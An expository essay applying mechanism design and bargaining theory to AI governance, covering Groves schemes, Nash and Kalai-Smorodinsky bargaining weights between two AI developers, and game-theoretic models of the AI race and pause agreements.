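When both are truthful, Developer 2 pays 8.5, so the planner collects 27 in total. The planner can't simply refund this money, because a refund that varied with a developer's own report would give it a reason to lie again. After these payments, the developers' combined utility is −1, compared with 21 without an agreement.

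Other fees would collect less, but in general no fees make the payments balance every time. To see why, suppose each developer's true stakes might be either as given or three times as large. What the planner pays out equals the highest reported sum:

| | Developer 2 ordinary | Developer 2 tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 ordinary | 26 | 32.7 |
| Developer 1 tripled | 98 | 78 |

For the books to balance, the two fees must add up to the amount in each cell. Each fee depends on only one developer's report, so the top-left and bottom-right cells together contain the same four fees as the other two cells. The two diagonals would therefore need equal totals, but one totals 104 and the other 130.7, so no set of fees can balance the books in every cell.

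A cleverer scheme won't solve this problem. Holmstrom (1979) extended a proof by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont that only Groves schemes always choose the best decision and make truth-telling optimal whatever others do. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that, in a broad class of problems, any scheme that nobody can manipulate misses the full optimum almost everywhere. Later work has tried to reduce the waste. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008) identifies Groves schemes that return as much as possible, meaning that no other Groves scheme avoids a deficit while always collecting the same or less.

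For AI developers, the scheme might have worse problems than the waste. Developer 1 would keep 13.5 under the scheme and 35.5 by refusing to take part, so somebody would have to force it to join. Groups can also coordinate their lies, and Green and Laffont (1979) note that no such scheme can withstand every coalition. A handful of companies that know one another well could probably form such a coalition. A Groves scheme also reveals only what actors would pay, so using it to compare utilities tends to give less weight to actors with less money.

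### Whether a company's utility should count

A company's utility function could be defined as the function that best explains its choices. This definition is useful for predicting what the company will do, but the function may not track anybody's welfare. A company that would go bankrupt if it finished second in a race might act as though second place were a catastrophe, even if its staff would find other jobs and its customers other suppliers. A government that expects to fall from power after losing has similar reasons to overstate what its citizens would lose.

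Some proposals count such bodies anyway. Vineis and colleagues define a stakeholder as any "real or symbolic entity" that a system's decisions influence. This risks double counting. Suppose a plan gives a company a gain of 6, all of which goes to its shareholders, and gives bystanders a loss of 10. A planner who counts the company and its shareholders separately sees a gain of 12 against a loss of 10 and approves the plan, even though it leaves people 4 worse off overall. Treating all actors alike is also strange when the actors are organisations, since the equal-range rule would give a start-up with twenty employees the same standing as a country. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) points out that the equal ranges come partly from this assumption, called anonymity, and that without it someone has to choose the weights on ethical grounds.

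In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) distinguishes the power to determine an outcome from the right to do so. In his framework, actors have standing because they have a stake in the outcome, and controlling a resource or holding a veto does not by itself give them standing. He acknowledges that stakes, too, must be put on a common scale before they can be used to set actors' weights.

The case for giving companies and states no weight of their own seems strong. Their gains matter to the extent that they reach people, and a planner can count those people directly. The case is harder to make for states, because many citizens care about governing themselves as well as about what their government delivers, but self-government is still an interest of the citizens. A planner can't ignore the organisations' utility functions, though, because if Developer 1 can leave an agreement, u1 determines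 whether it will, whatever weight it deserves.

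## Setting weights by bargaining

A developer that is free to refuse an agreement will sign only if it does better by signing. Bargaining theory starts from this fact to work out which deal the actors would reach. The weights then follow from that deal rather than from a judgement about how much each actor ought to count.

What each actor gets if there is no agreement is the disagreement point. For the two developers, this is the unregulated equilibrium of (9, 5), where Developer 1 gets 35.5 and Developer 2 gets −14.5. If they agree to maximise u1 + ρu2 instead, the earlier formulas for the best speeds give these gains over the disagreement point:

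g1 = 1/ρ − 4.5ρ²

g2 = 9ρ − 1/(2ρ²)

Both gains are positive only in the range of ρ found earlier, from about 0.382 to 0.606, which excludes equal weights.

### Nash's axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick one deal from such a range. He imagined two people who are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. They can agree on lotteries, so the set of possible utility pairs is convex. He then required four things of the deal:

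| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | No other possible deal is better for both |
| Symmetry | If the possible gains look the same from both sides, both gain equally |
| Scale invariance | Changing the unit of either utility doesn't change the deal |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Ruling out deals that the two wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the deal |

The only rule that satisfies all four is to maximise the product of the gains, (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2), where d1 and d2 are the utilities at the disagreement point.

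The proof starts with the deal that has the highest product of gains, measured in units that make each person's gain from it exactly 1. In these units, no possible deal has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that mixed a small chance of it with (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is the highest possible. The real deals therefore all fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which gains still never add up to more than 2. Efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1) from this larger set. Going back to the real set only removes deals that the two people wouldn't have chosen, so by independence they still choose (1, 1).

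### The weights behind a deal

Suppose a small change to the chosen deal adds Δ1 to Developer 1's utility and Δ2 to Developer 2's. The product of their gains, g1g2, then changes by about g2Δ1 + g1Δ2. Since the chosen deal maximises the product, no possible change can make this sum positive, so the deal also maximises a weighted sum of utilities with weights g2 and g1. Dividing both weights by g1g2 gives 1/g1 and 1/g2, so each actor's weight is the inverse of its gain, and ρ = g1/g2.

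Substituting the two gain formulas into this equation gives ρ³ = 1/9, so ρ is about 0.481. The speeds are about (7.56, 2.92), and Developers 1 and 2 gain about 1.04 and 2.16. Developer 2 gains roughly twice as much, so its utility has roughly half the weight of Developer 1's. If we measure Developer 1's utility in units a third as large, its gain triples and its weight falls to a third, so the speeds stay the same. Under equal weights, the same change of units moved the speeds from (6, 4) to (8, 2).

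Nash's own example is a barter between Bill, who owns five objects, and Jack, who owns four. Under the product rule, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so Jack's weight is 12/5 = 2.4 times Bill's. These weights reproduce the whole trade, object by object. The ball, for example, is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and it changes hands because 2.4 × 1 is more than 2. With equal weights the ball would stay with Bill. Jack would hand over the pen, toy and knife for the book alone and gain nothing. (Equal weights leave it open who gets the whip, the bat and Jack's hat.)

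### Payments

Nash also considered bargainers who can pay each other. If each one's utility rises in proportion to money, both make the same money profit. If the developers can transfer utility one for one, they should choose the speeds with the highest total utility, (6, 4), which gives them 26 instead of 21. To split the surplus of 5 equally, Developer 2 transfers 6 to Developer 1. Developer 1 then has 38 and Developer 2 has −12, a gain of 2.5 each.

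So Developer 1 would reject equal weights without payments, but with payments only equal weights are efficient. "Equal" here means equal in money. With the billion-dollar yardstick from the previous section, a dollar is worth three times as many units of utility to Developer 2 as to Developer 1. The speeds would be (8, 2), and Developer 1 would pay Developer 2 $4.5 billion, leaving each $3 billion better off.

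Lloyd Shapley turned this into a way to find weights when nobody can make payments. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley, 1967), an outcome is acceptable only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both efficient (it maximises the total) and equitable (it shares the gains fairly). *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (Aumann, 1983) describes the procedure as choosing some weights, pretending that weighted utility is transferable, and working out the fair division. The weights are right if the actors can reach that division without any transfers.

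| ρ | Speeds | g1 | ρ × g2 | Payment needed to equalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (8, 2) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 from Developer 1 |
| 0.481 | (7.56, 2.92) | 1.04 | 1.04 | None |
| 1 | (6, 4) | −3.5 | 8.5 | 6 from Developer 2 |

For two actors, this method gives the same answer as Nash's product rule, and it extends to larger groups. But it doesn't show that 1 unit for Developer 1 really matters as much as 2.08 units for Developer 2. That ratio results from the bargain, and a different disagreement point would produce a different ratio. Aumann notes that critics have often asked what the weights mean. He avoids the question in his own axioms, which refer only to what the players get, though Shapley thought the weights were at least as important.

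### Rival solutions

Of Nash's axioms, economists dispute independence the most. Aumann, who defends it, once sat on a committee that chose a speaker from three candidates. He then remembered that one of the losing candidates couldn't have come and suggested reopening the discussion. His colleagues, all eminent theorists, laughed at the suggestion, including one who had recently attacked the axiom in a seminar. Aumann grants that the axiom is less convincing if the solution is meant to be an average of what might happen, since removing possible outcomes can change an average.

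Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with monotonicity and showed that the new set of four axioms leads to a different solution. Monotonicity says that an actor should not lose when its opportunities improve. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the possible deals give the developers gains of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or any lottery between these. Nash's rule selects (75, 75). If (100, 70) then becomes possible, it selects that instead, because 7,000 is more than 5,625. Developer 2's gain drops from 75 to 70, although the most it could get alongside any given gain for Developer 1 has risen or stayed the same.

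The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule finds each actor's ideal gain, which is the most it could get without making the other worse off than at the disagreement point. It then gives both actors the largest possible equal fraction of their ideal gains. In the example just given, both ideal gains are 100, and the new deal raises both developers from 75 to about 76.9.

For the speeds, the ideal gains are 1.97 for Developer 1 and 4.09 for Developer 2. Nash's deal gives each developer 53 percent of its ideal gain, so the two rules agree, though they don't in general. They agree here because, in suitable units, the developers' possible gains form a symmetrical set. Efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance are then enough to determine the deal without the disputed axioms.

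Rules that compare the sizes of gains still disagree:

| Rule | ρ | Speeds | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 0.441 | (7.68, 2.73) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.481 | (7.56, 2.92) | 1.04 | 2.16 |
| Highest sum that harms neither | 0.606 | (7.18, 3.35) | 0 | 4.09 |
| Highest sum | 1 | (6, 4) | −3.5 | 8.5 |

With two bargainers, the Nash bargaining solution always lies between the deal that gives them equal gains and the deal with the largest total gain. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution*, traces this to a result by Shapley. With three bargainers, one of them can get more under Nash's rule than under either of the other two rules.

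### What happens without a deal

All these bargaining rules depend on the disagreement point, which in turn depends on power and law. An actor with a good fallback can hold out for more. Nash's rule also favours whoever needs a deal less. Suppose a millionaire and someone with $10 can share $100 if they agree on a split. If the millionaire's utility is proportional to money and the poor person's is the logarithm of their total wealth, Nash's rule gives the poor person about $34 and the millionaire $66. The first few dollars matter so much to the poor person that they settle for less.

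The next table changes only what happens to the developers if talks fail. The last column shows the payment they make if payments are possible and they choose (6, 4).

| Without a deal | Utilities | ρ | Speeds, no payments | Payment for (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs at its own best speed, (9, 5) | 35.5, −14.5 | 0.481 | (7.6, 2.9) | 6 to Developer 1 |
| Developer 1 runs at 10 instead | 35, −17.5 | 0.439 | (7.7, 2.7) | 7.25 to Developer 1 |
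| Neither may develop AI | 0, 0 | 2.26 | (2.2, 4.6) | 19 to Developer 2 |

If the law required both developers' consent for any development, Developer 2's weight would be almost five times as high, even with both developers' preferences unchanged. Taking (9, 5) as the disagreement point therefore in effect gives each developer a right to go fast, much like the "right to pollute" in climate economics.

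The second row shows why actors might try to worsen each other's fallback. Developer 1 can threaten to run at 10, which would lower its own payoff by 0.5 and Developer 2's by 3. If Developer 2 believes the threat, Developer 1 gets 36.9 instead of 36.5 from a deal without payments, and never has to carry it out.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to cover such threats. As Abreu and Pearce (2007) explain in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, each player first chooses a threat, and the two threats set the disagreement point. The players then get the Nash solution relative to that point. When payments are possible, a threat helps the player who makes it if it hurts the other player more. The developers' best threats are speeds of 12 and 6, which would give them 30 and −24. With these threats, the payment to Developer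 1 rises from 6 to 8, and Developer 2 ends up with −14, barely better than its −14.5 at (9, 5).

These threats are hard to believe in a single negotiation, because if talks failed, Developer 1 would rather run at 9 than at 12. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) studies a longer game in which the players act while they bargain and can sign binding contracts. There is a small probability that each player follows a fixed strategy whatever the other does. A rational player can then guarantee itself almost the payoff in Nash's theory by demanding exactly that payoff and carrying out its threat until the other side concedes. The paper adds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in such repeated settings than in Nash's original one. The prospect of an AI treaty could therefore make developers speed up while they negotiate it.

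With more than two developers, some of them could also threaten to sign a separate deal. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash's axioms to this case in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*. A group's fallback is then the bargain its members could strike among themselves, so a developer's weight in a global agreement could depend on which smaller agreements it might join.

### Deals that fail

Nash's bargainers know each other's preferences and always reach a deal, but real bargainers may not. Suppose Developer 2 can make one final offer to pay Developer 1 for a move to (6, 4), which is worth 8.5 to Developer 2. Developer 1 knows how much it would lose from the move, but Developer 2 thinks the loss is equally likely to be 3.5 or 8. An offer of 8 would always succeed and leave Developer 2 with 0.5. An offer of 3.5 would succeed half the time and leave it with 5 when it did, for an average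 of 2.5. Developer 2 therefore offers 3.5, and half the time there is no deal, even though a deal that benefited both was always available.

Differing beliefs about threats can be more dangerous. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considers AI agents that can't tell whether a threat is a bluff. Suppose the target would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. The target should give in if it puts the chance that the threat is real above 10 percent. If the threatener believes the target puts this chance at 20 percent, it commits to the threat. But if the target actually puts it at 5 percent, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, leaving both worse off. In Clifton's model this never happens if both sides start from the same probability, because the threatener can then predict the target's response.

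A signed deal can also fail if nobody enforces it. At (7.56, 2.92), each developer could double its gain by returning to its old speed while the other kept to the deal.

### Disagreeing about what is fair

Actors who all want to cooperate and know each other's preferences can still fail to do so if they favour different solutions. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study a game in which two agents each choose one of two options. If both choose the first, they get 4 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. The first option has the higher total, while the second is better for the worse-off agent. Tossing a coin between them gives 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the highest product of the two payoffs. Each of these solutions can be defended on principle, but two agents that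 follow different principles may both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues trained AI agents separately, then paired them with strangers. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, the strangers typically cooperated. In the game above and an unequal version of the coin game, the agents did slightly worse with strangers trained on the same idea of fairness, and much worse with strangers trained on a different one. In the unequal coin game, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

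The proposed remedy is an agent that accepts several fairness rules. When its partner deviates, it first checks whether the partner is following another acceptable rule. If so, it picks again from its own list, and it punishes only real cheating. In the simpler game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common. But a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility, because an agent that accepts two rules will end up following whichever one its partner insists on. Each developer therefore has a reason to give its own agent a short list.

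The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily solve this. An agent may reject unfair offers so that others can't exploit it, even when refusing leaves it much worse off, and two very capable agents may disagree about which offers are unfair. People's ideas of a fair offer also vary. In experiments where one person proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing, average offers from Western students usually fell between 42 and 48 percent, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent.

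Agents could instead bargain over which solution to use. Eric van Damme proposed a procedure for this in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986). Each side names a rule from a limited class, and if the results conflict, the range of possible deals shrinks and the sides apply their rules again. Both sides do best by naming Nash's solution. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, gets the same result with any rule allowed and any number of players. But somebody has to choose the procedure, and *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* points out undesirable properties of van Damme's version and of a rival one. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this regress as incompatibility problems "all the way down", since every method of settling the dispute favours someone.

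Both Clifton and the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore recommend that developers coordinate before they deploy their systems. They could build one joint system, build separate ones with compatible training, or agree only on how their systems will bargain and form beliefs in the most dangerous encounters. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests developers may find it easier to agree than their AI systems would later, because they don't yet know which arrangement would favour them but can already see the value of avoiding a conflict. That advantage shrinks as one developer pulls ahead and can tell which arrangement would suit it.

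### Why power affects the weights

A treaty's weights must give each party a reason to join. This is the main reply to the many people who would object that the weights should not depend on who can do the most damage. Caspar Oesterheld makes the argument in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, which asks how agents with different values should compromise. If a millionaire and a beggar give their preferences equal weight, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets little in return, so she has no reason to join. Oesterheld would choose weights that give everyone the same gain from the compromise, or perhaps gains in proportion to the resources each contributes. Equalising gains still requires comparing utilities, but he notes that a mistaken comparison does less harm here than in a plain sum, because everyone still gains even if the gains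 are divided differently than intended.

This reply is convincing about the limits. If nobody can force Developer 1 to sign and payments are impossible, a treaty with ρ = 1 will not exist, however fair it is. But the reply doesn't single out Nash's deal, because both developers gain at any ρ between 0.382 and 0.606, and a mediator could choose a value in that range on ethical grounds. It also doesn't justify rewarding threats, since a mediator can measure gains from (9, 5) and ignore any speed that a developer adopted just to improve its position.

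Payments weaken the influence of power further. If the developers can transfer utility one for one, they choose (6, 4) whether the fallback is (9, 5), a pair of threats or a ban on development. Power then determines who pays whom and how much, but not how fast each developer goes.

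## Equilibrium and joint optimum in models of the AI race

Models of the AI race extend the earlier game between two developers by adding a prize to compete for and a possible catastrophe that would end the game. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began this work in 2016 with a model in which teams go faster by cutting safety, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) later took up this model. In later models, racing can leave everyone worse off, but whether greater danger makes rivals slow down depends on the model.

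### Pause or build

People often describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side would like both to stop but does better by building, regardless of what the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post of August 2026, argues that this is wrong if the danger is great enough. In its game, two players, such as the United States and China, each choose to pause or build superintelligent AI. If neither builds, both get 0. If either builds, the winner loses control of its AI with probability q, in which case both get −D. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets −W. If both build, each is equally likely to win.

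| Your choice | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| Build | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

Building is always the best reply to a rival that builds, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way and building gives you an even chance of winning. Mutual building is therefore always an equilibrium. Building is the best reply to a rival that pauses only if (1 − q)W is more than qD. Mutual pausing is therefore an equilibrium too when

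q > W/(W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below the threshold and a Stag Hunt above it. The Stag Hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. They do best by hunting the stag, as long as each trusts the other to join in.

One player's win is the other's loss, so W cancels out of the joint payoff, which is −2qD if anyone builds and 0 if nobody does. A planner who weights the players equally would therefore pause at any positive risk. With unequal weights, a planner may prefer to let one player build if the risk is below the threshold. For example, with W = 1, D = 9 and a 5 percent risk, a player that builds alone expects a payoff of 0.5 and its rival expects −1.4, so a planner who gave the rival less than about 36 percent of the builder's weight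 would let the builder go ahead. With the same W and D, even a lone builder expects to lose if the risk is above 10 percent, so pausing is best for every set of positive weights.

Above the threshold, then, mutual pausing is both an equilibrium and the joint optimum, but the players may still end up building. The game's potential function, which tracks what each player gains by changing its own choice, helps to show how likely this is. Set the potential to 0 at mutual pausing. When the first player switches to building, its utility changes by (1 − q)W − qD, so the potential changes by the same amount. When the second player follows, it gains a further (1 − q)W. The potential at mutual building is therefore 2(1 − q)W − qD, and mutual pausing is the peak only if

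q > 2W/(2W + D)

With the same numbers, this is 2/11, or about 18 percent. Between 10 and 18 percent, pausing is an equilibrium, but the potential is higher when both build.

A player should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will pause too. At the second threshold, 18 percent, the confidence it needs is exactly one half.

| Risk of catastrophe | Build alone | Both build | Potential if both build | Confidence needed to pause |
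|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | −0.45 | 1.45 | Never enough |
| 15% | −0.5 | −1.35 | 0.35 | 63% |
| 30% | −2.0 | −2.7 | −1.3 | 26% |

At a 15 percent risk, a player that has no idea what its rival will do should build, even though both would be better off pausing. An agreement could work at that level of risk, but each side would need good evidence that the other was keeping to it. The post similarly says that the hard part of a pause treaty is verification and assurance.

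The post also notes that the first threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, though the second does. If the loss is 3W instead of W, the potential peaks at pausing only above 25 percent. Fear of losing therefore can't rule out a pause agreement, but it increases the trust needed for one.

Both thresholds depend heavily on the ratio of D to W. The post is partly a reply to a writer who thought that a pause could work only if the risk was well above 50 percent, which would be right if winning were at least as good as catastrophe is bad. One reader commented that winning might be that valuable to some decision-makers, such as those who expect AI to save them from dying of old age. For a pause to work, the risk must also exceed the threshold by each player's own estimates. If one side puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20, the first will build whatever the second does, so the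 second will build too.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the think tank RAND published a similar model in 2025, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people.) It also has two identical players who choose whether to accelerate. According to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, mutual restraint becomes a stable equilibrium in this model when the harm from the risk is greater than the advantage of moving first. In the pause-or-build game this condition is qD > (1 − q)W, which is the first threshold again. The RAND paper includes dangers besides loss of control, such as weapons made by non-experts and war between great powers, yet suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. The two works seem to differ less on the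 structure of the game than on which side of the threshold the world is on.

### More firms, less safety

In a model with only two choices, a player can't choose to build more carefully. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets any number of firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

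A simpler example shows why. Suppose each firm has one unit of resources. Its chance of winning is its share of all firms' spending on speed, and if it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals the fraction it spent on speed. A firm that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe gives every firm a payoff of −1. With N firms, each spends a fraction (N − 1)/(3N − 1) on speed in equilibrium.

| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff to a firm that stays out |
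|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

With four or more firms, each expects the race to leave it worse off. Each still takes part, because if it stayed out it would still suffer from any catastrophe its rivals caused and would have no chance of the prize. Delay does no harm in this example, so the firms would jointly do best by spending almost everything on safety. They don't, because a firm that speeds up takes some of its extra chance of winning from its rivals and passes most of the extra risk on to them.

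Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which reaching AGI has a negative expected value for a firm, yet firms race anyway. Below that size, the expected value is positive. Dziuda's explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, is much like the one in the example: a firm can't escape a catastrophe by leaving the market, so it may as well try to win.

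The number of firms also changes the effects of other policies. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses when the market passes the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can also spend more on safety. Limiting computing power in such a market could therefore raise the chance of catastrophe.

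If one firm convincingly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and sometimes all of them gain. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this is one reason AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the race, since common rules ease the pressure to keep up with rivals. The model also supports creating a cautious public AI project, which could lead private firms to take more care.

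### A loss that cancels out

Tan's model begins later, when AGI is nearly ready and each of two states must decide whether to deploy it first. AGI is safe with probability π, and safe AGI is worth V. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. The other state, the follower, receives a share s of the value. If the AGI is unsafe, both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

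Follower: sπV − (1 − π)D

A state that expects its rival to deploy compares these two lines. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both, so it cancels. The state prefers to lead whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2s)π)

and D has no effect on this threshold, however large it is.

The two developers would do something similar if each believed its rival would make up for any slowdown. Each would then treat total speed as fixed and ignore its own dislike of it. They would run at (10, 8) instead of (9, 5) and get 32 and −22, which is worse for both.

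Tan's planner adds the two states' payoffs, so it counts the catastrophe twice and deploys only if πV exceeds I + 2(1 − π)D. The table gives the threshold that AGI's value must exceed in each case, assuming that AGI is safe with probability 0.8, deployment costs 10 and the winner takes everything.

| Condition | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
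| Leading is better than nobody deploying | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| A planner would deploy | 62.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 30 and D is 100, the leader expects −6 and the follower −20, so each state would rather lead than follow, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. A larger D widens this region.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone take the danger more seriously, would not slow the race by itself. It could even speed it up. Suppose D is 100, and a state thinks that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.85 and its rival's with probability 0.75. Letting the rival go first adds 10 to the state's expected loss from catastrophe. This increase equals the cost of deploying, so the state would rather lead however little AGI is worth. If each state thinks its own AGI would be safer,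 both hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

One remedy is a liability that only the leader bears. Tan finds that the leader would wait as long as the planner if it were liable for an extra 2D after an unsafe deployment. Pigou's pollution tax would charge it only D, the harm to the other state, which is too little here because the leader's own loss has cancelled out and the liability has to replace that too. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the loss from global ruin, so the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive. A smaller liability would still raise the threshold.

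Nobody could collect damages after a true catastrophe, so Tan would have the leader deposit the money beforehand and lose it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Because deploying without a certificate makes the loss certain, the deposit can be smaller than the 2D rule implies. With the numbers above, a liability that applies only if the AGI is unsafe has to be 200, but the deposit has to be only 40, which is the expected loss that the planner counts in addition to the leader's own (2 × 0.2 × 100). Finding a body that could withhold the certificate from a state and keep its money would be the harder problem.

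The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to pay out part of its gains. In the example, giving the follower 40 percent raises the threshold for leading from 12.5 to the planner's 62.5. The required share grows with D but stays below one half. At one half, neither state would want to go first. Tan recommends combining the two remedies and adding verification, which would calm the early part of the race. Verification alone could make the end of the race worse, because a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

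### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would hold AI to a safe pace without government intervention. Several heads of AI companies backed this idea in September 2026. In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate (the hazard) that may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

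Fudenberg and Koh compare a strategy in which both firms always race at full speed with a pacing strategy. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold advance at speed g, which carries no risk. A firm that is behind races to catch up. A firm that is ahead may race a little further, then pauses until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. If the firms are level but slightly too advanced, both pause. If they are far too advanced, both race, because waiting for safety would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. Pacing therefore has to begin before capabilities get too far ahead of safety.

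Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which racing from the safety threshold would be worth as much as it is under the true hazard, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, and no equilibrium in which level firms pace forever |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
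| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

Firms that race instead of pacing gain 1 − g in speed. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), where β is the harm that one firm's progress does to the other's profits, so they prefer joint pacing only when the hazard exceeds that amount. A leader whose rival will race regardless gives up growth of (1 − g)α by slowing down, so it does so only if the hazard is higher still. The region with two equilibria exists because of β.

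In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The next table uses these numbers and a constant hazard above the threshold. Values are per unit of initial profit.

| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibria | Longest delay in detection that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
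| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.40 | Both | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Both | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing | Any |

The model has no planner, but comparing the two values shows whether the firms have a coordination problem. At a hazard of 0.6 or 0.9, both firms prefer pacing but may still be stuck racing. At 0.3, both prefer racing, so they have nothing to coordinate on. Any conflict is then between the firms and everyone else, because the firms in this model lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the losses to society. If the sum of the discount rate and the hazard is below α, there is also an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than by pacing.

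Faster safety research helps by lowering both cutoffs, because racing then offers less extra speed. If g rises to 0.9 in the illustration, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. More patient firms also find pacing easier to sustain when the hazard rises with distance, since they give more weight to the dangers a long race leads to.

The last column of the table concerns hidden capabilities. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a firm could race for a while before its rival noticed. With a delay of L, it would gain a lead of (1 − g)L and keep it even if the rival then raced too. In the middle region, pacing remains an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough. The limit is 0.61 units of the model's time at a hazard of 0.9, and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Outside evaluators who could see unreleased models would shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, which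 tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Below the lower cutoff, transparency wouldn't help, since the firms would rather race even if each could see everything the other did. Above the upper cutoff, pacing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay. With hidden capabilities, however, mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every hazard.

### Does danger restrain a race?

In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe does not slow the race, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, a higher hazard favours restraint. The mathematics is sound in both cases. The results differ because the models rest on different assumptions about what will happen if one side holds back.

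In Tan's comparison, if one firm holds back, its rival deploys at once, and the rival's AGI is exactly as likely to be unsafe as the first firm's would have been. Holding back therefore changes who gets the prize but not the chance of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses stops the frontier from moving, so the hazard stops rising and then falls as safety catches up. The rival may also pause when it draws level. One firm's restraint makes both safer for a time, and perhaps permanently.

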